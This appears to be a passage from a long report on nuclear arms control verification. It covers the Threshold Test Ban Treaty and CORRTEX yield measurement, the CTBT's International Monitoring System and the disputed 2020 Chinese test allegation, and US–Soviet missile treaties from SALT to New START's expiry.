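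By June 1988 the official reasoning had also become circular, because it treated poor measurement as evidence of guilt. William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a congressional committee that the United States wanted to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so. He said this was why the administration called it "likely the Soviets are violating the treaty". In his first compliance report, in February 1990, President George H. W. Bush made the weaker claim that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

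### The Reagan administration's case

Reagan openly opposed a full test ban. In February 1986 the House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for immediate ratification of the two treaties and new talks on a full ban. Reagan answered in a letter to Senator Robert Dole (Reagan Library, 1986). He argued that the United States depended on nuclear deterrence and needed some testing to keep its weapons safe, reliable and effective. He said a full ban could come only after deep arms reductions and much better verification.

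He also blamed Moscow for the poor verification. The letter lists American offers that the Soviet Union had not taken up: three approaches in 1983, a 1984 proposal to exchange experts who would measure each other's tests, and an unconditional invitation in 1985 for Soviet experts to bring any instruments they liked to Nevada.

A week later Reagan sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a more specific proposal. Reagan would move towards ratifying both treaties if Moscow accepted an on-site verification method called CORRTEX, the Los Angeles Times reported in *New A-Test Proposal Sent to Gorbachev*. Experts from the two countries met in Geneva that summer. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Study on Soviet-United States Nuclear Testing* (1986) described the meeting as a chance to present verification improvements that were "needed and achievable at this time".

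In January 1987 Reagan asked the Senate to approve the treaties on the condition that he would not complete ratification until the Soviet Union had agreed to direct yield measurements at the test site and the Senate had approved that agreement. He argued that because the limit constrained American weapons development, the United States had to know that it constrained the Soviets equally. He would consider any other direct method at least as accurate as CORRTEX and no more intrusive. Once the treaties were in force, he would begin talks on limiting and eventually ending tests, alongside a programme to reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons.

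### A cable beside the bomb

CORRTEX measures the shock wave before it becomes an ordinary seismic wave. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts then calculate how fast the shock wave expanded, and use that speed and the properties of the rock to work out how much energy the explosion released.

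The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. It based this figure on four trials in Nevada, and the claim applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock that Americans had tested in before. Officials often left out the condition about rock when they compared CORRTEX with seismology.

A CORRTEX estimate depends heavily on the measured distance between the bomb and the cable. For an explosion near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysts must also choose which few milliseconds of the recording to use. For an American test called Piledriver, with a known yield of 62 kilotons, a wide time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons. A narrower window gave 60, but analysts knew to choose it only because of earlier tests in similar rock.

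In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, concluded that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when the committee asked for it. The next year a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A seismic station in Norway, thousands of kilometres from the test site, had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. This gave the agency's conclusion some support, though four explosions are a small sample.

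The larger drawback was that CORRTEX cannot detect a hidden test. It works only when the testing country announces an explosion months ahead and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it was suitable for verifying a yield limit but useless for verifying a complete ban. It could still have been very useful for calibration. A few cable measurements at the Soviet site would have confirmed the yields that Moscow reported and established the site correction. Ordinary seismic stations could then have monitored every later test.

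### The Joint Verification Experiment

By December 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed to let Americans use CORRTEX at its test site. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. Several dozen Soviet scientists also went to Nevada and watched Americans use CORRTEX to measure an American test.

The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX measured this American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". TASS added that distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of equipment Washington considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

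The two results are compatible. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a CORRTEX reading of 155 kilotons is consistent with any true yield between about 119 and 202 kilotons. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit, and they were probably right. But Soviet officials and many American seismologists had argued for years that a reading slightly above 150 kilotons was not evidence of a Soviet violation, and the American officials were now relying on the same argument.

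The experiment still had a large political effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to ratification. Hafemeister similarly thinks the American government needed the cable measurements in Kazakhstan before it would stop alleging a violation and accept compliance, although better treatment of the geology should have been enough.

### The protocol of 1990

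The 1974 protocol has five paragraphs, while its replacement has more than ten sections and specifies details as small as the number of translators. Under the new protocol, each side's verification rights depended on the planned yield of the other's test. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the hole and take rock samples. Above 50 kilotons, it could use the cable method, make its own seismic measurements inside the testing country, or do both. If it chose not to use the cable method, it could still inspect the hole.

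The testing country had to give at least 200 days' notice and state whether the planned yield would exceed 35 or 50 kilotons. The other side had 20 days to choose its verification methods. For seismic measurements, each country opened three stations to the other: Tulsa, Black Hills and Newport in the United States, and Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk in the Soviet Union. Up to five foreign specialists could work at each one.

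Many of the rules protected secrets. The cables ran beside a nuclear weapon and could have picked up information about its design, so the testing country supplied a device that blocked every signal unrelated to yield. Its own staff took any photographs of the cable work. The visitors made two identical copies of their recordings, and the testing country chose which one to keep.

Another provision applied if large tests became rare. In each of the first five years, if a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, the other could use the cable method on two of its largest tests at or below that yield. From the sixth year, the guarantee fell to one test. The stated purpose was to build confidence and improve each side's national technical means. In effect, the parties had agreed to keep supplying each other with calibration data, an exchange the 1974 protocol had tied to ratification.

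Bush sent the treaties to the Senate on June 28, 1990, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, and both entered into force that December. The measurement rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after entry into force, from late June 1991. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test on October 24, 1990, so the United States, after years of demanding the right to measure Soviet tests, never used it under the treaty.

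### Was verification the real obstacle?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing and used the uncertainty about yields to delay them. The agencies that judged whether the United States could verify a test limit included those that most wanted to keep testing. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues". CORRTEX could not monitor a full test ban, so the more time negotiators spent on it, the easier it would be to resist such a ban.

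The authors were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was suing the American government for Soviet test data and had agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 to set up three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. Their account also shows that supporters of a full ban shared the blame, since Carter chose not to seek ratification in the 1970s. Moscow left several American offers of joint measurement unanswered.

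But the administration's response to other chances to improve monitoring supports their case. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the plan, while its officials complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. A government mainly worried about measurement error would have accepted the stations. When the treaties reached the Senate, Bush insisted on an undefined period of implementation before any talks on further limits, although Reagan had promised to begin such talks immediately after ratification.

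The verification concern was partly real. Washington could not independently confirm a Soviet yield before 1988, and it ratified the treaty once it could. Technical reasons less easily explain why this took so long, or why better monitoring did not lead to a lower limit.

### A plan to lower the limit in steps

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment described how better monitoring could lead to lower limits. The two countries would first reduce the limit from 150 kilotons to 10, which existing methods could monitor with high confidence. But from the start they would build a network designed to monitor tests as small as 1 to 2 kilotons. The network would have advanced seismic stations throughout the Soviet Union and would be calibrated with a series of explosions, with yields confirmed by CORRTEX or a similar independent method.

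The parties would also make small tests harder to hide. They would test only at declared sites and below the water table, where an explosion passes more of its energy into the rock. They would ban muffling a test in a large cavity. Large chemical explosions, which can look like small nuclear ones, would need arrangements such as advance notice and inspection.

In 1988, experts' estimates of the smallest test that a good network could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. They could not settle the disagreement in theory, but could have settled it with data from some years of the network's operation. The parties would then have lowered the limit to whatever level experience supported, and reviewed it periodically as seismology improved.

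The plan would have collected the data needed for the next limit while the current one was in force, whereas under the 1974 treaty calibration data was withheld until both sides had ratified. The agency acknowledged that it had considered only what seismologists could monitor, and that governments might want a higher or lower limit for other reasons. A government that wanted to keep testing large weapons would have had little reason to accept even the first step, because a limit of 10 kilotons would have ended most of that work however well the network performed.

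## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size in any environment. It opened for signature on September 24, 1996, and 187 states had signed it by early 2026. It has never entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network is operating anyway. Seismologists from rival governments had started planning such a network twenty years before the treaty existed.

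### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts had met in Geneva from time to time since 1958 to advise diplomats on detecting tests. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian participant, recounts that two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left a July 1973 meeting convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. In July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference created one, the Group of Scientific Experts. Soviet scientists missed its first session but soon joined.

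The group had a narrow mandate to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the communications to connect them and the centres that would process the data. It did not have to decide the political question of how much monitoring would be enough for a treaty.

The group divided its data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal a station detected, such as its arrival time, amplitude and frequency. Level II was the recorded waveform, which was far larger and which stations would send only for events of special interest. In early trials in 1978, analysts read the measurements off paper records by eye and sent them by telex over the network that weather services used.

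Three large trials followed. In 1984 the Group of Scientific Experts tested the exchange of Level I data, and reported that this was the first such test to make regular use of the weather network. In 1991 participants also exchanged waveforms, over faster links, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed them.

The third trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000 and replaced the separate centres with a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia. Under the plan, 58 primary stations would supply the main data and 93 auxiliary stations would add detail. More than 50 countries took part. The prototype's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, an average of more than 50 a day.

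Treaty negotiations had opened in Geneva in 1994, so diplomats were drafting the verification rules while a version of the seismic system was already running. The conference could adopt a treaty only by consensus, which it failed to reach in August 1996. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote on September 10, according to *30 years later* (2026), an anniversary article from the physicians' group IPPNW.

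The treaty kept the single data centre, now in Vienna, and the division of seismic stations into primary and auxiliary, with 50 primary stations. Many of the group's scientists went to work for the new organisation or represented their governments there. The organisation received the prototype's software in stages until early 2002. The treaty's designers also added three networks for other kinds of signal, modelled on the seismic one.

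### How the network finds an explosion

The International Monitoring System uses four kinds of sensor. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive material from the air, and 16 laboratories analyse the samples. Radioactive material is the best proof that an explosion was nuclear, but a well-contained underground test may release none.

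The finished system will have 337 facilities, of which 307 were certified as of February 2026. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the system, announced full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time that July, in *HA08 North repaired*.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains how the seismic part works. At each station, a computer compares the average strength of the signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, which mostly reflects background noise. It registers a detection when

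short-term average / long-term average > threshold.

Many stations are arrays of several sensors. If the noise at each of *N* sensors is independent, combining their recordings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √*N*. In theory, an array of 16 sensors could therefore pick up signals four times weaker than a single sensor can, though the real gain is smaller.

The data centre then works out which detections come from the same event. Waves from one source reach nearer stations first, so software searches for a place, time and magnitude that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts check the software's list of events and search for any it missed. About 60 percent of the events in the final bulletin come from the automatic list.

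The last step is screening, which filters out events that are probably natural, such as earthquakes deeper than anyone can drill. Compared with earthquakes, explosions also tend to produce stronger compression waves relative to shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. An annex to the treaty's protocol lists the measurements to use.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, says the system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This is better than the 1,000 tonnes its designers aimed for, but the treaty sets no lower limit on the explosions it bans. The United States and the other main nuclear powers understand it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some small weapons experiments briefly produce such a reaction, and VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that they would violate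 the treaty. No seismic network could reliably detect all of these experiments.

### North Korea's tests

The network's first hard test came on October 9, 2006, when North Korea set off a nuclear explosion with a yield of less than a kiloton. The network was far from finished, but its seismic stations recorded the explosion, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026).

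This record shows that the network can detect small explosions, but not how well it would detect those a state tried to hide. North Korea announced its tests, and the five that followed the 2006 test were larger. In a more ambiguous case, a scientist argued from radioactive traces that North Korea had also carried out two very small explosions in April and May 2010. Seismologists searched the records of a particularly sensitive station and found no sign of a significant explosion on the days in question.

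### A working network and no inspections

The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification on November 2, 2023, to put itself on an equal footing with the United States, according to *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German policy institute SWP.

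The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The reasons included concerns about the safety and reliability of the American arsenal and doubts about verifying a ban in Russia and China. But the United States has observed a moratorium on testing since 1992. China, whose last acknowledged test was in 1996, also says it supports a moratorium.

The signatories built the network through a Preparatory Commission, which they created to have the verification system ready when the treaty enters into force. Its staff started work in March 1997. States that have not ratified the treaty, including China, Russia and the United States, help fund the commission, although SWP noted in August 2026 that the United States had not yet paid that year's contribution.

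Because the network operates provisionally, it depends on host countries to keep sharing data. After an explosion at a Russian military site in August 2019, four of Russia's six radionuclide stations stopped sending data, which raised suspicions that Moscow had switched them off. Two soon resumed, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* recounts that the US State Department reported in 2020 that China had blocked access to data from its seismic sensors. Yet Russia finished the last of its 32 stations in August 2023, less than three months before it revoked its ratification of the treaty.

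On-site inspections, by contrast, cannot take place until the treaty is in force. Any party will then be able to request one if it suspects a test. The Executive Council will have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members will have to approve.

No state can yet use its right to request an inspection, so the CTBTO rehearses inspections instead. From October 10 to November 20, 2026, about 250 experts took part in an exercise in Namibia with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). They had to search about 900 square kilometres for planted evidence, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026). Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that Russian experts were taking part. The organisation held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

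### The accusation against China

On October 30, 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and cited Russian and Chinese tests. His energy secretary soon played down the announcement. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also threatened to resume testing. In 2020, the United States had accused Russia, without giving details, of conducting tests that released nuclear energy, which Russia denied.

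The accusation against China became much more specific on February 6, 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, and had muffled it in an underground cavity to conceal it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct U.S. accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory.

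Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna used this statement to rebut the charge, as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported. But on February 17, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not establish their cause, so his first statement, though accurate, did not clear China.

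The American case relied on a seismic station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the treaty's monitoring network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, put the event's magnitude at 2.75 and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

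Independent analysts were less certain. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compression waves, consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images, though a carefully hidden test might leave none.

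SWP takes the accusation more seriously. The State Department estimated the apparent yield at 10 tonnes. If a cavity in rock had weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be

10 × 20 = 200 tonnes to 10 × 40 = 400 tonnes.

SWP argues that this would be unusually large for the conventional and subcritical experiments that the treaty permits. But the calculation assumes that China muffled the explosion, which is part of what needs to be proved. Without that assumption, the estimate remains 10 tonnes.

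SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. The published data do little to support this. The coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart, though the distance does not rule out a collapse, because locations for such weak events can be badly wrong.

Kitov looked again at the data for June 21 to 23 using a more sensitive method, which searches for signals that resemble those of known past events. It found 30 events in the wider region, where the official bulletin had listed one. Most occurred during the day, which points to mining and other industry, though no analyst has reviewed them individually. The official bulletin for that part of Asia is roughly complete only above magnitude 4.0. On the logarithmic magnitude scale, the ground motion from an event of 2.75 is smaller by a factor of about

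10^(4.0 − 2.75) ≈ 18.

A tremor this small is therefore not suspicious in itself. The American case depends on the tremor's location and the shape of its signal.

A prompt inspection might have settled the question by finding fresh drilling, a cavity or radioactive gas. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls on the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites in the meantime. The association and other groups had suggested this in 2005, when some states called the idea premature. The Biden administration later invited observers from the other four major nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined. By October 2026 nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations.

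Tests this small could still be useful. The US National Academies concluded in 2012 that undetected tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve warheads. Of the three largest nuclear powers, China has the most to gain because it has acknowledged only 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union.

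### Why better monitoring has not brought ratification

When the Senate voted on the treaty in 1999, the CTBTO's staff had been working for only two and a half years. The Arms Control Association considers the network more effective now than the treaty's negotiators expected, yet the Senate has not voted again. Russia withdrew its ratification when the network was nearly complete, for reasons unrelated to the network's sensors. If weak monitoring had been the main obstacle, at least some of the states that have not ratified should have moved closer to doing so as monitoring improved.

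Some doubt about verification is still reasonable, because the network can miss very small tests. Inspections could reduce that doubt, but they become available only after ratification. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had the same flaw, but its two parties could get around it by exchanging calibration data early. Under the comprehensive treaty, any one of 44 states can block inspections by not ratifying.

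The network may even have weakened one incentive to ratify. Signatories already receive its data, so entry into force would mainly give them the right to request inspections, and they would have to accept inspections of their own sites in return. For a country with secrets at its test site, that may be a poor trade. The Preparatory Commission could build stations before the treaty was in force because each host agreed to them, but inspections matter most when the host would rather refuse, so they need a binding treaty.

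## US–Soviet missile treaties from SALT to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles through a series of separate treaties, and monitoring grew from one to the next. In 1972 each side used satellites to count the other's missile launchers. By 2011 American inspectors could visit a Russian base, choose a missile and count its warheads. Those visits stopped in 2020, and the last treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

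### Limiting what satellites could count

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in Helsinki in November 1969. In May 1972 they produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. The offensive missile agreement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement*, barred both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. It also limited the United States to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union to 950.

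A fixed launcher is usually a silo, a concrete shaft that takes a long time to build and cannot move. American satellites had photographed Soviet territory since 1960, and by 1968 intelligence analysts were confident enough to say that no new ICBM complexes had appeared there in the past year. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified documents, suggests this confidence persuaded officials to rely on satellites to verify a treaty.

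Satellites were much less useful for counting missiles and warheads than for counting launchers, because a state can store spare missiles indoors and a missile's nose cone hides its warheads. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a paper for the US Congress, concluded that the negotiators limited launchers partly because of what monitors could and could not see. Mobile launchers were also hard to count. The United States withdrew its proposal to ban mobile ICBM launchers to finish the agreement. It declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

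### Protecting the satellites

Article V of the agreement contains the same promises on verification as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and later treaties copied them. Neither side would interfere with the other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. The ban had a large exception, since neither side had to change its current practices for building, converting or overhauling weapons. A shipyard that already worked under cover could continue to do so. The American delegation was worried enough to state for the record that the article mattered for submarines being fitted out or berthed.

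Both governments had reasons to accept these rules. In late 1970 Soviet negotiators made clear that they wanted to protect their satellites. The Americans wanted their satellites protected without publicity, because the existence of their spy satellites was secret. In 1969 the head of NASA had proposed a separate, open satellite system used only for checking treaties, but the US government did not take up the idea.

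The parties took disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides met in private. Lowenthal stresses that the commission was a place to negotiate, not a court, so raising a complaint did not guarantee a remedy.

### The warheads SALT I left out

By 1972 the United States was fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. SALT I limited neither MIRVs nor the total number of warheads, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 ICBM launchers and the United States 1,054, but the American lead in warheads and accuracy made up for the difference.

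The launcher count therefore became a poorer guide to each side's strength. The Soviet Union had not tested a MIRV when the talks began. By November 1978 it had 704 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and the United States had 1,046, according to figures agreed by both governments and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. A declassified study released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, warned that SALT I's ban on concealment covered a shrinking share of the features that affected strategic stability.

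Difficulty with verification only partly explains this gap. An American government paper at the National Security Archive concluded that a ban on deploying MIRVs would need intrusive inspections of missiles, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. But monitors could watch flight tests from outside the country, and a government was unlikely to trust a MIRV it had never tested. An American participant in the talks told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials thought their government would have accepted a ban on testing MIRVs. Nixon and Kissinger had rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). The American lead in MIRV technology probably made a ban less attractive.

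A test ban would also have been hard to define. American satellites returned their film to Earth in capsules, and the next model would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported that the observable differences between a film capsule and a warhead were not clear enough to make a ban verifiable.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 used counting rules for MIRVs. If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them and was assumed to carry the largest number of warheads tested. So monitors only had to watch tests and count launchers. The US defense secretary, Harold Brown, told the Senate that a new missile needed 20 to 30 tests before it was reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them.

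The rules overcounted warheads. The American Minuteman III, for example, had flown with seven warheads but reportedly carried at most three. Lowenthal calculated that if a later treaty limited total warheads by counting each missile at the number it had flown with, the 550 missiles would count as 3,850 warheads (550 × 7), although they carried about 1,650. Counting the real number would require looking inside the missiles, which Lowenthal thought would probably not be acceptable to the Soviet Union, "and perhaps not to the ...".

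### Gorbachev and the first inspectors

Nazarkin (2021) calls the early 1980s one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, the United States had not ratified SALT II, and in late 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race and improve relations with the West. He dropped the old Soviet position that inspection was mainly a cover for spying. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to American seismic stations near its main nuclear test site and, at a conference in Stockholm, accepted inspections of its military exercises in Europe. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

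The INF Treaty stationed inspectors at missile factories to check what satellites could not. Lowenthal had pointed out in 1982 that monitors could tell from outside that a factory was busy, but could not identify its product without seeing it leave. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk for 13 years. They watched every truck that left to make sure that none carried the banned SS-20 missile, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared missile sites, 20 a year at first, then 15 and finally 10.

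The United States also limited the inspections it would accept. It had demanded the right to inspect almost any suspicious site, but it backed away from that demand in 1987 when Moscow showed that it might agree. American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their own sensitive facilities.

### Counting warheads on individual missiles

START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range forces and allowed inspectors to visit them. It still used a counting rule, which assigned each existing missile type a number of warheads, listed in a shared database (treaty text, hosted by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor). Because inspectors did not count actual warheads to reach a total, the treaty relied heavily on telemetry, the technical data a missile transmits during a test flight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each side had to share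 these data.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and a total of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two governments had agreed to make verification simpler and less costly than under START I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). They exchanged telemetry for at most five launches a year. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the Votkinsk plant, so that American satellites could look for it, but the two governments did not restore permanent monitoring there.

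The new system depended on checking declarations against each other. A database recorded the location and technical details of each side's weapons, and every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number. When one moved or changed status, its owner sent a notification. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Michigan Public (2026) that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Inspectors could then visit a base and compare the weapons there with the declarations. A missing missile, an unexpected identifying number or an extra warhead would reveal a false entry.

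Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" visits to places that held only non-deployed ones. START I had allowed 28. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that one Type One visit could check what had previously taken two, so the new quota was worth

10 × 2 + 8 = 28.

A small number of visits can deter false declarations because the host does not know which missile the inspectors will choose. Suppose a country understates the warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors examine one randomly chosen missile on each of ten visits. The chance of finding at least one false declaration is

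1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

After three years it is about 96 percent, but the calculation covers only missiles in the database. Finding an undeclared missile at a secret site still depended mostly on satellites and other intelligence.

### From suspension to expiry

The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. NTI's *The End of New START* recounts that the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused. Russia complained that its inspectors did not have equal access. It also called off a meeting of the treaty's commission planned for November 2022, and in January 2023 the United States declared that it could no longer certify Russian compliance.

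President Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending New START, though it would keep to the numerical limits. According to Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, his conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. Neither condition concerned how well the inspections worked. The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors.

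The United States and Russia continued to monitor each other's arsenals by satellite, but American estimates of Russian warheads became less certain. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not give Russia's totals because Russia had stopped supplying data. The department thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly, but it had detected no large breakout. Monitors were in roughly the same position as in 1972, able to count launchers better than the warheads on them.

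In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the reports did not say whether it would include verification.

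No binding limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces has replaced New START, and neither country has a right to inspect the other's forces. The treaty's rules against interference and concealment have also lapsed. Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* judged that such non-interference rules did more to shape the use of space than the Outer Space Treaty. A week after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Without inspections, the United States cannot reliably check whether Russia is keeping to the warhead limit. Russia also said in 2023 that it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but those notices do not reveal the size of an arsenal.

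On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

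### Did the early treaties lead to the inspections?

Later negotiators reused much of SALT. The INF Treaty and START I repeated its rule on non-interference. Reagan's officials attacked SALT's verification standards but reportedly planned to build START partly on the SALT framework and its data. New START adapted the measures of START I.

The talks also led to better satellites. In 1969, to save money, the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, a satellite designed to photograph large areas in detail. A CIA official then showed that the American proposals for SALT all assumed HEXAGON's pictures would be available, and Nixon reversed the decision. As with the 1963 test ban, an agreement without inspectors gave a government a reason to pay for better monitoring from outside.

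But the evidence that political change brought in the inspectors is stronger. In fifteen years, SALT had not led to the inspection of a single missile base. The first inspectors came under the INF Treaty, which covered missiles that SALT had not limited and so had no weaker agreement on those missiles to build on. At about the same time, the Soviet Union also accepted inspection of nuclear tests and military exercises, which a gradual improvement in missile treaties does not explain. An earlier Soviet government had agreed in 1976 to admit observers to some peaceful nuclear explosions, but it did not extend this to missiles.

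Deeper cuts also made inspection more necessary because, as Lowenthal warned, a hidden stock of weapons matters more as permitted forces shrink. A hundred secret warheads would have been about 1.3 percent of the roughly 7,500 on ballistic missiles in 1982, but 6.5 percent of New START's limit. Gorbachev was willing both to make large cuts and to admit inspectors, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

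The loss of inspections after 2020 is further evidence that politics mattered more than experience. SIPRI observed in 1985 that technical problems stay solved once they are solved, while political progress can reverse almost overnight. By 2020, Russian and American inspectors had years of practice counting each other's warheads. That experience would make a new treaty easier to write and carry out, but it could not keep the bases open to inspectors after relations collapsed.

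## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

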